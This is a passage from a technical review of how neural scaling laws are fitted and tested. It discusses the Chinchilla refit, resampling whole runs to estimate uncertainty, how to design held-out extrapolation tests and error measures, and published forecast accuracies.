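| 0.5 | 2.000 | 0.316 | 0.000 | 2.040 |
| 0.6 | 2.027 | 0.290 | 0.005 | 2.051 |
| 0.7 | 2.046 | 0.272 | 0.009 | 2.061 |

Any exponent from 0.4 to 0.6 matches all three losses to within 0.005, so measurements with an error of that size could not rule out any of these values.

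*Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) applies this shortcut, called variable projection, to the five-constant law. A grid of 32 values for each exponent takes 1,024 evaluations, which would allow only four values per constant in a search over all five. In the paper's synthetic example, the objective's most curved direction was about 350 billion times as curved as its least curved when all five constants were free, but only 11 times when the search covered just the exponents. With the larger imbalance, an optimizer can easily stop before A and B have converged. Variable projection's advantage is therefore reliability, since both searches recovered the constants almost perfectly on noise-free data.

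The shortcut doesn't apply directly to the Huber loss or to errors measured in log loss. Weighting each squared error by 1/L² approximates squared error in log loss and keeps the problem linear. The solution is a good starting point for a Huber fit. For the law with a compute term, the search covers three exponents instead of two.

### What went wrong with the Chinchilla fit

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, refitted Hoffmann and colleagues' law without access to the original data. They reconstructed 245 runs from a scatter plot in the original paper, reading the exact position and colour of each point from the plot's drawing commands. The position gave the model size and compute, and the colour gave the loss to within about 0.01. They left out the five runs with the fewest tokens per parameter, whose losses were unusually high, and fitted the other 240 with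 the same objective and starting grid as Hoffmann and colleagues.

| Constant | Hoffmann and colleagues | Refit | Standard error of refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.693 | 1.817 | 0.03 |
| A | 406 | 482 | 125 |
| B | 411 | 2,085 | 1,293 |
| α | 0.339 | 0.348 | 0.02 |
| β | 0.285 | 0.366 | 0.02 |
| Exponent of best N in compute | 0.454 | 0.513 | 0.02 |

Three things pointed to an error in the original fit. The published law fitted the reconstructed losses badly. It also implied a best ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter, although Hoffmann and colleagues' two other methods gave about 20, the ratio they had used to train Chinchilla. Finally, the reported confidence interval for the exponent of the best model size ran only from 0.454 to 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such a narrow interval would require about 600,000 runs, and Hoffmann and colleagues probably had fewer than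 500.

Most of the poor fit came from rounding. The paper gives β as 0.28, but a comment in its source file gives 0.2849. At 100 billion tokens, the rounded exponent makes the data term 13% too large, which adds about 0.04 to the predicted loss. The table lists the unrounded constants, which still fitted significantly worse than the refit.

The remaining error came from the optimizer, as one of Hoffmann's co-authors confirmed. Hoffmann's team had averaged the Huber losses over the runs instead of summing them. The two objectives have the same minimum, but averaging over 400 runs makes every improvement 400 times smaller. The improvements fell below the optimizer's tolerance, so it stopped before reaching the minimum. The same thing happened when the team refitted resampled data to estimate the uncertainty. The constants barely moved from their starting values, so the intervals were far too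 narrow. Summing the losses or tightening the tolerance avoids the problem. Mlodozeniec and Frei's version of the standard procedure also averages the losses and keeps the software's default tolerance, so early stopping may explain part of the excess they measured.

The refit implies about 20 tokens per parameter, in line with the other two methods. Its predictions differ from the original fit's much less than its constants do. For the example model of 100 million parameters and 5 billion tokens, the unrounded original fit predicts a loss of 3.19 and the refit 3.20. For Chinchilla, they predict 1.92 and 1.97. Within the range of the runs, a fivefold change in B has little effect on the predictions because changes in E and β largely offset it.

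*Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) independently repeats the analysis with 115 points from a figure. It estimates the exponent of the best model size at about 0.50, with an interval 0.045 wide, more than forty times the published width. Hoffmann and colleagues' main conclusion, that parameters and tokens should grow together, therefore still holds, but the best ratio of tokens to parameters for very large runs remains uncertain. Besiroglu and colleagues find that any ratio from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter is consistent with the data at 10^26 FLOPs or more.

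### How much each choice matters

Errors like this are hard to catch because few papers give enough detail. Li and colleagues surveyed 51 papers and found that 28 described their curve fitting and 19 provided analysis code. They also refitted the Chinchilla form to the reconstructed Chinchilla runs, to Porian and colleagues' runs and to their own models of 12 million to 1 billion parameters, changing one choice at a time to see which details matter.

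They compared five ways of choosing starting values:

- all 4,500 points of Hoffmann and colleagues' grid
- the 1,000 grid points with the lowest objective
- the single grid point with the lowest objective
- 100 points chosen at random
- Hoffmann and colleagues' published constants

On the reconstructed runs, fitting from the published constants gave almost the same constants, even though the full grid found a lower objective. Agreement with a published law is therefore poor evidence for a fit that started from that law's constants. On Porian and colleagues' runs, every method except the single best grid point gave nearly the same law. On Li and colleagues' runs, the full grid gave the law furthest from the published one. Li and colleagues conclude that a dense search is necessary and that fitting fewer constants at a time is more stable. Setting α equal to β, for example, removes one constant.

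Changing the objective had a smaller effect. Squared error, absolute error and the Huber loss on loss or log loss gave laws that were closer together than those in most of the other comparisons, though the recommended token budgets still varied widely. Most optimizers also reached similar solutions, and the exceptions followed no clear pattern.

The fitted law can depend heavily on which runs are included. When Li and colleagues kept only runs with at most 18 tokens per parameter, the law's optimal ratio was below 18 for budgets above 10^22 FLOPs, and when they kept only runs with at least 22, it was above 22. Dropping all models above about 100 million parameters also shifted the optimal ratio substantially. Restoring the five outliers that Besiroglu and colleagues had excluded raised β from 0.37 to 0.45 and B from 2,085 to 12,530, with a standard error of 61,650, although the outliers made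 up only 2% of the runs and the Huber loss limited their weight.

Using checkpoints from partway through training only sometimes stabilised Li and colleagues' fits, whereas Choshen and colleagues saw a much clearer benefit. Part of the difference may be that Li and colleagues trained their own models with cosine decay, under which a mid-run checkpoint is not equivalent to a finished run. Li and colleagues' fits were also less stable when they chose the best learning rate for each model than when they used one rate for all. They suspect their grid of rates was too coarse, so the chosen rate was off from the true optimum by a different amount for each model.

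These experiments measure how much the results change with each choice, but they don't establish which choice is right. Li and colleagues judged the laws mainly by their recommended model sizes and their distance from published laws. They did not test the laws' predictions on held-out runs.

### Resampling whole runs

The bootstrap is a standard way to estimate uncertainty. It refits the law to many new datasets, each the same size as the original and drawn from it with replacement, so some runs appear several times and others not at all. The spread of the results is the estimate of uncertainty. Besiroglu and colleagues computed their standard errors from 4,000 such datasets, in which each point was the final loss of a separate run in the original data.

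With several checkpoints per run, the points are no longer independent. Suppose 20 runs have 50 checkpoints each, and a run's random seed shifts its whole curve up or down. The 1,000 losses then contain only 20 independent errors. Resampling individual checkpoints treats them as 1,000 and makes the standard error of the average loss about seven times too small (the square root of 50). The fix is to resample runs:

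1. Draw 20 runs with replacement from the original 20.
2. Include all the checkpoints of a run each time it is drawn.
3. Refit the law until it converges, ideally from several starting points.
4. Save the full set of constants and repeat about 1,000 times.

*Fault-tolerant foundation models* (2026) resamples experimental runs in this way 1,500 times. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) draws runs separately within each model size, so every size appears in every sample. If runs were drawn from all sizes together, a set of 20 runs with only one at the largest size would lose that run in 36% of the samples. The paper refits every sample from the full grid of starting values, but it refits only the terms for repeated data and holds the five constants of its basic law fixed, so its intervals leave out some of the uncertainty.

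Another common method refits the law to random subsets of the data. *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts* (2026) draws 90% of the observations without replacement 100 times and reports the range of the results. These intervals are probably about three times too narrow because any two subsets share most of their data. For a simple average of independent measurements, the spread between 90% subsets is a third of the true standard error. Schaipp's standard deviations, from five fits that each leave out a fifth of the data, are about half as large as they should be for the same reason.

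Resampling does not help when there are too few runs. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) calls a bootstrap from three points "essentially degenerate", because the points leave the fit almost no freedom. With a single run at each model size, resampling runs within each size always returns the original dataset. One can instead simulate the noise by estimating from repeated seeds how much the losses vary, adding random errors of that size to the fitted curves, and refitting. Each error shifts all the checkpoints of a run together.

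Long runs can also outweigh short ones in the fit itself. If some runs still have many more checkpoints than others after thinning, dividing each checkpoint's term in the objective by the number of checkpoints in its run gives every run the same total weight. This also shrinks the objective, which should be scaled back up so that the optimizer doesn't stop too early, as it did in the Chinchilla fit.

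### Reporting constants that move together

Separate intervals for the constants can mislead even when each interval is correct, because they don't show which values fit the losses together. In the table for the three-loss curve, an exponent of 0.4 with a floor of 1.96 and an exponent of 0.6 with a floor of 2.03 both match the losses to within 0.005. Separate ranges of 0.4 to 0.6 for the exponent and 1.96 to 2.03 for the floor also include an exponent of 0.4 with a floor of 2.03, which misses at least one of the losses by more than 0.03 whatever the coefficient.

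In the Chinchilla refit, the standard error of B is 62% of the estimate, but most of that uncertainty comes from β. If β changes by one standard error, B must change by a factor of 1.66 to keep the data term the same at 100 billion tokens. The rescaled coefficient, which is the size of the data term at a typical number of tokens, is known much more precisely.

Plotting the bootstrap constants against each other in pairs, as *Fault-tolerant foundation models* does, shows how they are related. In that study the coefficients for N and D were only weakly correlated, so strong correlation between them is not universal. A table of correlations is more compact but can hide a curved relationship. Mlodozeniec and Frei mapped all the near-best constants for a one-resource law and found that the constants formed a long, bent region. The full list of bootstrap solutions is the safest record, because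 readers can calculate a best model size or a forecast from each complete set of constants. The list accounts for noise in the runs but not for errors in the formula, because every solution assumes the same formula.

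## Setting up the extrapolation test and measuring the error

Errors in the formula show up only when the law has to predict losses that played no part in the fit.

### Why a close fit is not enough

Rosenfeld and colleagues had already predicted the performance of large configurations from small ones, but many later papers reported only the constants that best fit their measurements. In *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision*, Alabdulmohsin, Neyshabur and Zhai (2022) argued for judging a scaling law by its extrapolation error instead. In their main example, they modeled an image classifier's error rate as a floor plus a power of the number of training examples, and fitted this to measurements up to 500 million examples. Exponents from 0.24 to 0.40 fit those measurements almost equally well. The best fit was 0.24, but 0.40 gave the best predictions between one and two billion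 examples.

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues found the exponent 0.40 by looking at the later measurements, so nobody could have picked it in advance. Their example shows that a close fit doesn't determine the exponent, but it doesn't show how to find the right one.

They also compared formulas on about 90 learning curves, fitting the first half of each curve and predicting the rest. For language models of 17 million to 1.07 billion parameters, a pure power law had 9 to 25 times the error of a power law with a floor. But these tests are fairly easy, because they extrapolate by only a factor of two and the model size never changes within a curve.

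### Held-out sets in order of difficulty

Suppose a law is fitted to models of 10 to 100 million parameters, all trained for 10,000 steps on batches of 500,000 tokens. The table shows an example of each kind of held-out set, with distances given as multiples of the largest value used in the fit.

| Held-out set | Example | N | S | C | Mainly tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random points inside the grid | 50 million parameters, step 5,000 | inside | inside | inside | smoothness of the losses |
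| Later checkpoints of a fitted model | 100 million parameters, step 20,000 | 1× | 2× | 2× | step term |
| Larger model, familiar length | 1 billion parameters, step 10,000 | 10× | 1× | 10× | parameter term |
| Larger model trained longer | 1 billion parameters, step 100,000 | 10× | 10× | 100× | all terms together |

Holding out random checkpoints is a very weak test of extrapolation, because each one has fitted neighbours on the same loss curve. With the refitted Chinchilla constants, the 100-million-parameter model's loss at step 5,000 is within 0.0025 of the average of its losses at steps 4,000 and 6,250, so averaging gives an error below 0.1% without any scaling law. The neighbours also share a random seed, so the test misses any error the seed adds to the whole curve.

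Holding out whole runs at random removes the shared seed, but the fitted runs still include neighbours of the held-out runs in the grid. *Practical Scaling Laws* calls this near-interpolation. For the Chinchilla form on Farseer, a public collection of about 400 language-model runs, the paper reports a typical error of 0.9% on both the fitted runs and the randomly held-out runs, and 2.2% on the runs with the most compute. *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (2026) sensibly reports two separate errors, one from leaving out a single configuration at a time and the other from fitting runs below a compute threshold and predicting those above it.

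Later checkpoints test the step term, but a single curve can't separate the floor from the parameter term. As in fitting, the learning rate has to stay constant or the law has to account for its decay. *Delphi Midtraining Interactive Scaling* fits the first part of each run and predicts the final validation loss on mathematics. It reports the mean error and also the worst, which matters when a project depends on one run.

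Evaluating larger models at step counts within the fitted range tests the parameter term, and also the compute term if the law has one, since C grows with N. *Scaling Laws For Data-Constrained Dense Retrieval* leaves out each of its five model sizes in turn. Only leaving out the largest tests extrapolation to a bigger model, because the three middle sizes lie between fitted ones. At step 10,000, the billion-parameter model has seen only 5 tokens per parameter, compared with 50 for the largest fitted model. Training it to 50 would take 100,000 steps, which is the hardest test in the table.

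Most people want to forecast the loss of larger models trained for longer. An accurate prediction for one such model can still be misleading, because a parameter term that is 0.03 too high and a step term that is 0.03 too low cancel exactly. Testing extrapolation separately in model size and in training steps reveals these errors.

The name of a held-out set is a poor guide to its difficulty. *Skaling* describes seven large Farseer runs as "far extrapolation", but *Practical Scaling Laws* puts the same runs at 1.7 to 5.4 times the largest compute in the main collection, compared with 113 times in *Predict before you train*. A multiple of compute doesn't show how the extra compute was used, because 100 times the compute can mean ten times the parameters and ten times the steps, or the same model trained 100 times longer. A test report should therefore give the distance in N, S and C, along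 with anything else that changed. In the particle-physics study, for example, the fitted runs made less than one pass over the data and the test runs made about 2.8 passes.

A single split also measures the error at only a few extrapolation distances. *Practical Scaling Laws* covers more distances with the same runs by ordering them by scale, fitting the lowest 40% and predicting the rest. It then raises the cutoff five percentage points at a time, up to 85%, refitting each time.

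### Fixing the law before the test

The cutoff, the formula and the coefficients have to be fixed before anyone looks at the held-out losses. Otherwise those losses influence the choice of law, and the error measured on them understates the extrapolation error.

For example, in the robot study described earlier, Zholus and colleagues compared four formulas and adopted the one that best predicted their held-out models. Its error on those models was a little under half the four formulas' average error. Selection alone could produce an advantage that large. If four equally good formulas had independent, normally distributed errors, the smallest error would on average be about a third of the typical one. The same formula predicted best on both datasets, which counts in its favour. But an unbiased estimate of its accuracy would require testing it on a model that wasn't used to choose the formula.

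The usual remedy is to divide the runs into three groups. With six models from 10 to 320 million parameters, each twice the size of the one before, the procedure could be:

1. Fit each candidate formula and cutoff to the models of 10 to 80 million parameters.
2. Choose between them by their error on the 160-million-parameter model.
3. Refit the chosen law with that model included, and write down the constants.
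4. Predict the 320-million-parameter model once.

Choosing the formula by its error on held-out runs is fairer than choosing it by closeness of fit, because extra constants always allow a closer fit. For this reason, *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* compares its more complex formula with the Chinchilla form on held-out runs. But runs used to choose the formula or the cutoff can't also serve as the final test.

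The most convincing test is a prediction made before the larger model exists. If the model already exists, readers have to trust that nobody adjusted the law after a poor first prediction. *ArchSpace* (2026), a study of language-model architectures, froze its coefficients and then trained the larger models. *Predict before you train* followed the same order. Marin, an open language-model project, pre-registered a forecast for a run of 10^23 FLOPs, according to its model card *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*.

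### Four measures of error

Let L_i be the measured loss of held-out point i, L̂_i its predicted loss, n the number of points and L̄ the mean of the measured losses.

- Signed relative error = L̂_i/L_i − 1
- Relative MAE = (1/n) × Σ |L̂_i − L_i|/L_i
- RMSE of log loss = √[(1/n) × Σ (ln L̂_i − ln L_i)²]
- R-squared = 1 − Σ (L̂_i − L_i)² / Σ (L_i − L̄)²

With this definition, which *ArchSpace* also uses, the signed error is positive when the predicted loss is too high and negative when it is too low. Authors should always state the convention. *Scaling Laws Under the Microscope* (Ivgi, Carmon and Berant, 2022) defines the error as measured minus predicted, but the signs in its results table follow the opposite convention.

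Relative MAE averages the sizes of the errors and ignores their direction. Choshen and colleagues list this as a limitation of their results, because errors in the same direction do little harm when the aim is to rank candidate models. If a law overpredicts the losses of two models by 3% each, it still ranks them correctly.

RMSE on the log of the loss also measures relative error, but squaring makes it more sensitive to large misses. Three perfect predictions and one 4% miss give a relative MAE of 1% but an RMSE of about 0.02.

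Relative and absolute errors can move in opposite directions. *Scaling Laws For Data-Constrained Dense Retrieval* reports an RMSE of 0.047, in the units of the predicted quantity, and a mean relative error of 3.3% when it holds out each model size in turn. When it predicts the largest models on the most data, the RMSE falls to 0.021 but the relative error rises to 4.5%, because the values are smaller.

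R-squared compares the law's predictions with a constant prediction equal to the mean of the held-out losses. A perfect law scores 1, the constant scores 0, and a law that does worse than the constant scores below 0. This is a demanding comparison, because nobody knows the mean in advance. Some software instead reports the squared correlation under the same name. Squared correlation ignores any constant offset, so a law that overpredicts every loss by the same amount would score 1.

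### A small error with a negative R-squared

These measures can rank two laws in opposite orders. Suppose one law is tested on four losses in a narrow range and another on four losses in a wide range:

| | Narrow range | Wide range |
|---|---|---|
| Measured losses | 2.60, 2.58, 2.56, 2.54 | 4.0, 3.5, 3.0, 2.5 |
| Errors | +0.03 each | +0.1, −0.1, +0.1, −0.1 |
| Mean signed relative error | +1.2% | −0.3% |
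| Relative MAE | 1.2% | 3.2% |
| RMSE of log loss | 0.012 | 0.032 |
| R-squared | −0.8 | 0.97 |

For the narrow range, the relative errors are 0.03/2.60, 0.03/2.58, 0.03/2.56 and 0.03/2.54, which average 1.2%. The squared errors add up to 4 × 0.03² = 0.0036. The mean loss is 2.57, and the squared distances from it are 0.0009, 0.0001, 0.0001 and 0.0009, which add up to 0.0020. R-squared is therefore 1 − 0.0036/0.0020 = −0.8.

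For the wide range, the relative errors are 2.5%, 2.9%, 3.3% and 4.0%, averaging 3.2%. The squared errors sum to 0.04 and the squared distances from the mean of 3.25 sum to 1.25, so R-squared is 1 − 0.04/1.25 = 0.97.

The reversal comes from the spread of the measured losses. The narrow losses span only 0.06, so an error of 0.03 is half their range. Guessing 2.57 for every model would have given a relative MAE of 0.8%, which is lower than the law's. The wide losses span 1.5, so an error of 0.1 is small by comparison.

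R-squared depends on the spread of the held-out losses, so a low value on a narrow set doesn't prove that the law is useless. *Skaling* reports R-squared only for random points inside the grid, because its extrapolation sets have few points and cover a narrow range. Relative MAE doesn't depend on the spread and is easier to compare across sets, but a small error on a narrow set doesn't prove that the law is good, so it needs to be compared with a baseline's error.

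Ivgi and colleagues were early in pairing the two kinds of measure, using R-squared for closeness of fit and mean relative error for predictions of larger models. They trained small language models, fine-tuned them on nine language tasks and fitted a power law in parameter count to the results on each task. In one test, they used models with one to six layers to predict the scores of models with seven and eight. The mean error was 2.0% on both MNLI, a test of logical inference, and MRPC, a test of recognising paraphrases, although R-squared was 0.97 for MNLI and 0.76 for MRPC. On SST-2, which classifies film reviews as positive or negative, the error was only 0.5% but R-squared was 0.95. They attribute this to a shallow trend, since all eight model sizes scored between 79.4% and 88.5%.

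They suggest trusting predictions when the R-squared of the fit is at least 0.95. On the four tasks that met this threshold, they predicted the score of a model 14 times larger than the largest fitted one, by parameter count, to within 3%. On four of the other five, they missed by 5% to 18%. However, they derived the threshold from these same nine tasks, and R-squared measures only how well the curve matches the fitted points. In Kricheli and colleagues' experiments, the narrow design had the higher R-squared on the fitted runs but made worse predictions. A high R-squared is therefore a reasonable screen, but it doesn't replace an extrapolation test.

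### Error as a share of the reducible loss

Relative errors look small partly because the measured loss includes the floor, which doesn't change with scale. With a floor of 1.8, the narrow losses have reducible parts of 0.80, 0.78, 0.76 and 0.74. An error of 0.03 is about 4% of the reducible loss, more than three times its percentage of the total loss. For the wide losses, the same calculation gives 8% on average and 14% for the lowest loss.

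In the refitted Chinchilla law, the reducible loss of the best model at each compute budget C falls as C^−0.18, so reducing it by 4% takes about 24% more compute. A forecast error of 4% of the reducible loss, which is 1.2% of the total loss here, is therefore as large as the improvement from training with about a quarter more compute.

The reducible error depends on a fitted floor, which may be wrong. If the floor were zero, as it nearly was in Schaipp's fit, the reducible error would equal the ordinary relative error. It is best to report it with the total error and to state the floor. The error in nats needs no floor and is easy to convert to perplexity. An error of 0.03 nats is an error of about 3% in perplexity at any loss.

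### Simple baselines

A baseline shows how much of the accuracy comes from the scaling law. Three are cheap to calculate.

The last observed loss is the natural baseline for predicting the loss at later checkpoints, since using it means assuming no further improvement from training. On the three-point curve fitted by hand earlier, the last measured loss was 2.079 and the true loss at four times as many steps was 2.040. The baseline is off by only 1.9%, so a law with a 1.5% error would improve on it very little.

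For larger models, the equivalent baseline is the lowest loss among the fitted models. Choshen and colleagues used this and also the loss of the fitted model with the most compute. The baseline errors averaged 18% across their families and almost never fell below 5%, so an error of 4% was an achievement there, but it wouldn't be on a flatter curve. The five held-out losses in *Predict before you train* range only from 0.758 to 0.786, and guessing their mean for every model would have given an average error of 0.9%, compared with 0.26% for the law.

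Dividing the law's error by the baseline's makes tests on different curves easier to compare. If the best fitted model in the narrow example had a loss of 2.62, the baseline's average error on the four losses would be 0.05, and the law's error of 0.03 would be 60% of that. If the best fitted model in the wide example had a loss of 4.5, the baseline's error would be 1.25, and the law's error of 0.1 would be 8% of that.

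The third baseline, a power law in one resource, is much harder to beat. *Skaling* groups its runs by tokens per parameter and holds out the eight with the most compute in each group. It fits a floor plus a power of C to each group's remaining runs, and compares these fits with one joint law in N and D fitted to the remaining runs from all groups. The one-resource fits don't show how to divide a budget between parameters and tokens, but they are well suited to forecasting at a single ratio. If such a forecast is all that's needed, the joint law is worth using only if it predicts at least as well.

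### Comparing the error with seed noise

The measured loss of a held-out model also depends on its random seed. Suppose seeds change the loss with a standard deviation of 0.02, roughly Kaplan and colleagues' estimate. If the four narrow losses come from four separate runs, seed variation gives their average error a standard error of 0.02/√4 = 0.01, so the average overprediction of 0.03 is unlikely to be noise. If they are four checkpoints from one run, they share a seed, so the standard error is still about 0.02 and the same overprediction could easily be chance.

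Noise in the fitted runs also affects the forecast. Lourie and colleagues explain that with a known floor, extrapolating a power law is essentially a linear regression on logarithms, so each measured loss contributes to the forecast with a fixed weight. For five model sizes, each twice the one before, and a forecast for a model 16 times the size of the largest, the weights from smallest to largest are −1.0, −0.4, 0.2, 0.8 and 1.4. If the reducible loss of the largest fitted model is 1% too high, the forecast reducible loss is 1.4% too high, while the same error in the smallest makes it 1.0% too low.

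If the losses of all five fitted models have independent errors of 1%, the forecast has a standard error of 1.9%. Adding 1% for seed variation in the held-out model brings the expected miss to 2.2% of the reducible loss, even if the law is exactly right. For a model 256 times larger than the largest fitted model, the standard error of the forecast alone is 3.2%. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) also describes this error as growing with the logarithm of the extrapolation distance, and adds that estimating the floor increases the uncertainty further.

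An error smaller than the seed noise is therefore partly luck, and one such success is weak evidence about the next forecast. Repeating the held-out run with new seeds measures the noise at that run's size. Marin released its held-out models at 10^21, 10^22 and 10^23 FLOPs with several seeds. When repeats at full size take too much compute, a few at the largest feasible size are the next best option. Noise estimates from other people's models are a poor substitute, since those from Kaplan and colleagues and from Choshen and colleagues differ several-fold.

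## How accurate the predictions have been

In published tests on models larger than those used in the fit, the typical error of a scaling law has ranged from about 0.3% to 8%. How far the law was extrapolated explains little of that range. Some forecasts at more than 100 times the fitted compute were accurate to within 1%, while one for a model only eight times larger than any in the fit was off by about 4%.

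### Four formulas on the same large models

The robot study by Zholus and colleagues comes closest to the full procedure, because it tests several formulas on larger models at many training lengths. They fitted each formula to 47 checkpoints of models with 22 million to 2 billion parameters, then tested its predictions on 33 checkpoints of larger models, 21 with 4 billion parameters and 12 with 8 billion. Three of the formulas depend on compute alone, and the fourth is a version of Caballero and colleagues' general law, in N and D, so none is a plain additive law in N and S.

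| Formula | Constants | Mean error, real-robot recordings | Mean error, simulated kitchens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor plus one power of C | 3 | 0.0020 (0.9%) | 0.0037 (2%) |
| The same, with an exponent that varies with log C | 4 | 0.0006 (0.3%) | 0.0014 (0.7%) |
| Floor plus a power of C whose exponent changes once | 6 | 0.0010 (0.4%) | 0.0018 (0.9%) |
| General law in N and D | 19 | 0.0014 (0.6%) | 0.0057 (3%) |

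The percentages are approximate. They assume losses of 0.23 and 0.19 for the large models, which is about where the fitted curves put them.

These errors look small partly because the losses were nearly flat by then. On the real-robot recordings, the best formula predicts an improvement of only about 0.01 between 10^22 FLOPs and the largest run, at 9.5×10^22. The simplest formula's error of 0.0020 is about a fifth of that improvement. The extrapolation is also modest, since the 8-billion-parameter model has four times the parameters of the largest model used in the fit and uses 3.8 times as much compute per step. The 33 checkpoints come from only two model sizes, so they amount to far fewer than 33 independent tests.

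The general law did worst on the kitchens, which is unsurprising for a law with 19 constants fitted to 47 checkpoints. The comparison with the compute laws is a little uneven, though, because Zholus and colleagues scored the general law at each checkpoint's actual N and D, while a law in C alone gives the same prediction for every model trained with the same compute. They describe fitting the compute laws only to the lowest loss at each budget in the main text, but to all 47 checkpoints in the appendix. If the held-out checkpoints include inefficient combinations of model size and training length, some of the compute laws' error comes from ignoring those differences rather than from extrapolation.

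A formula could also predict well with implausible constants. On the kitchens, the six-constant formula's change of exponent fell at 2.6×10^36 FLOPs, more than ten trillion times the compute of the largest run, yet its prediction was off by only 0.0018.

Zholus and colleagues counted the operations in a training step for each model size instead of using 6ND. Each step processed 7.19 million tokens, so the two methods are easy to compare:

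| Parameters | 6ND per step | Counted per step |
|---|---|---|
| 22 million | 0.95×10^15 | 1.56×10^15 |
| 8 billion | 345×10^15 | 305×10^15 |

The 6ND approximation of compute is 39% too low for the smallest model and 13% too high for the largest. From the smallest model to the largest, 6ND grows 364-fold, while the compute found by counting operations grows 196-fold. An error that changes steadily with model size bends the curve, and a formula with an adjustable bend could easily fit that error and seem more accurate than it is. Counting the operations rules this out as the reason for the four-constant formula's success.

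### Forecasts at over a hundred times the compute

*Predict before you train* extrapolates much further, using the ordinary Chinchilla form. The researchers fitted this form to 136 combinations of model size and compute budget, none above 3×10^18 FLOPs, and then trained five larger models to classify jets, the sprays of particles that collisions produce.

| Parameters | FLOPs | Measured loss | Predicted loss | Error |
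|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 million | 1.4×10^19 | 0.7859 | 0.7807 | −0.66% |
| 35 million | 3.0×10^19 | 0.7706 | 0.7732 | +0.34% |
| 67 million | 5.7×10^19 | 0.7675 | 0.7678 | +0.04% |
| 126 million | 1.1×10^20 | 0.7634 | 0.7633 | −0.02% |
| 397 million | 3.4×10^20 | 0.7583 | 0.7567 | −0.22% |

The mean absolute error is 0.26%, and the largest miss is for the model with the least compute.

All five models trained on 3 billion jets, so the differences between their losses test only the parameter term. From the smallest model to the largest, the measured loss falls by 0.0276 and the predicted loss by 0.0240, 13% too little. The data term was more accurate. The law was fitted to runs with at most 1 billion jets, and it predicts that tripling that to 3 billion lowers the loss by 0.049. If that drop were wrong by 10%, all five predictions would be off by about 0.6% in the same direction, but their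 errors average only −0.1%.

Some of this agreement could be luck, because other things changed as well. The large models used batches of 16,384 jets instead of 512. They also repeated the data, and the reported loss is smoothed training loss, so the validation loss might have been higher.

For language models, the most impressive result per run is older. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, started from the Chinchilla form and assumed equal exponents. With k for the tokens per parameter, N is √(C/(6k)) and D is √(Ck/6), so the law becomes

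L = E + (a × k^η + b × k^−η) / C^η, with η = α/2.

Gadre and colleagues fitted this formula's four constants to five runs. Four of the runs trained models with 11 to 411 million parameters on 20 tokens per parameter. Runs at a single ratio aren't enough to estimate a and b separately, so the fifth run trained an 11-million-parameter model on 320 tokens per parameter.

The fitted law predicted the validation loss of two much larger runs to within 0.7% each. One run trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on 900 billion tokens (640 per parameter), and the other trained a model with 6.9 billion parameters on 138 billion tokens (20 per parameter). If compute is estimated as six times parameters times tokens, these runs used about 370 and 280 times as much as the largest fitted run. At a loss of 3, an error of 0.7% is about 0.02, which is close to the variation between random seeds that Kaplan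 and colleagues estimated.

The five runs needed only about 100 GPU-hours, but they followed a search over 435 model configurations. Runs at 5 tokens per parameter deviated from the trend. For models trained on English web text, losses on German were predictable, but predictions for code often had large errors, so a law that works on one validation text may fail on another.

Su and colleagues report the largest jump in model size, to 550 times the parameters of the largest fitted model. They estimated the constants in Kaplan and colleagues' formulas from models of 1 to 60 million parameters, then predicted the loss curves of a 2-billion-parameter model on web text and a 33-billion-parameter model on code. In their plots, the predicted curves closely match the measured ones after warm-up.

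A plot is a coarse test, however. On an axis running from a loss of 8 to 2, an error of 0.03 is 0.5% of the height, about the thickness of the line. Yet by the refitted Chinchilla law used earlier, lowering the loss by that much can take a quarter more compute. The result is good evidence that the formulas keep roughly the right shape up to 33 billion parameters, but weaker evidence that they predict the final loss accurately.

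### Larger errors over shorter distances

Besnier, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can 5.500 Hours of Driving Take You?*, studied models that turn noise into driving video. Their validation loss is the squared error in the predicted direction from noise to video, not a cross-entropy. They trained 11 model sizes, from 1.6 million to 1.1 billion parameters, on 10 million clips each and fitted a floor plus a power of the parameter count N to the best loss at each size. The average error on the fitted points was 0.56%.

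That law predicted a loss of 0.0746 for a 9-billion-parameter model trained on 10 million clips. A second law, fitted to the best loss at each compute budget, predicted 0.0753. Besnier and colleagues then trained the model and measured a loss of 0.0781. They report a 3.6% error for the second prediction.

The error is slightly larger when the predicted and actual losses are compared at the same 10 million clips, because the measurement was taken after 12 million. A curve later fitted to the 9-billion-parameter model's own losses gives a loss of 0.0786 at 10 million. Compared with that value, the compute law's prediction was 4.2% too low. The prediction from the law in N was 5.1% too low, about nine times that law's error on the points used to fit it.

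The miss is more serious when compared with the improvement from scaling up. The 1.1-billion-parameter model had reached 0.0828 on 10 million clips. The compute law predicted that the larger model would improve on this by 0.0075, but it improved by about 0.0042, little more than half the predicted amount.

Besnier and colleagues blame the learning rate, which they had to cut from 10^−4 to 10^−5 after 3.2 million clips because training became unstable. This is plausible, but one run can't show whether the change in training or a wrong formula is responsible. The fitted floor of the large model's curve, 0.0748, is within 1% of the forecast, but this isn't the independent confirmation they take it to be, because the forecast was for a run of 10 million clips and the floor is the loss after unlimited training.

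The largest error comes from *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, which extends the Chinchilla form to repeated and paraphrased text:

L = E + A/N^α + B/(D + ηD′)^β.

D is the number of fresh tokens and D′ the number of repeated or paraphrased ones. The factor η, normally between 0 and 1, is the value of one of these relative to a fresh token, and it falls as D′ grows. After fitting models of 14 and 30 million parameters, the researchers predicted runs with up to 600 million parameters, 160 fresh tokens per parameter and 64 passes over the data. The RMSE of the log loss on these runs was about 8%. They then repeated the test with larger models in the fit:

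| Largest fitted model | Runs fitted | Runs held out | Fitted β | RMSE, fitted runs | RMSE, held-out runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 million | 103 | 204 | 0.34 | 0.048 | 0.079 |
| 60 million | 173 | 134 | 0.35 | 0.047 | 0.049 |
| 100 million | 180 | 127 | 0.35 | 0.046 | 0.050 |
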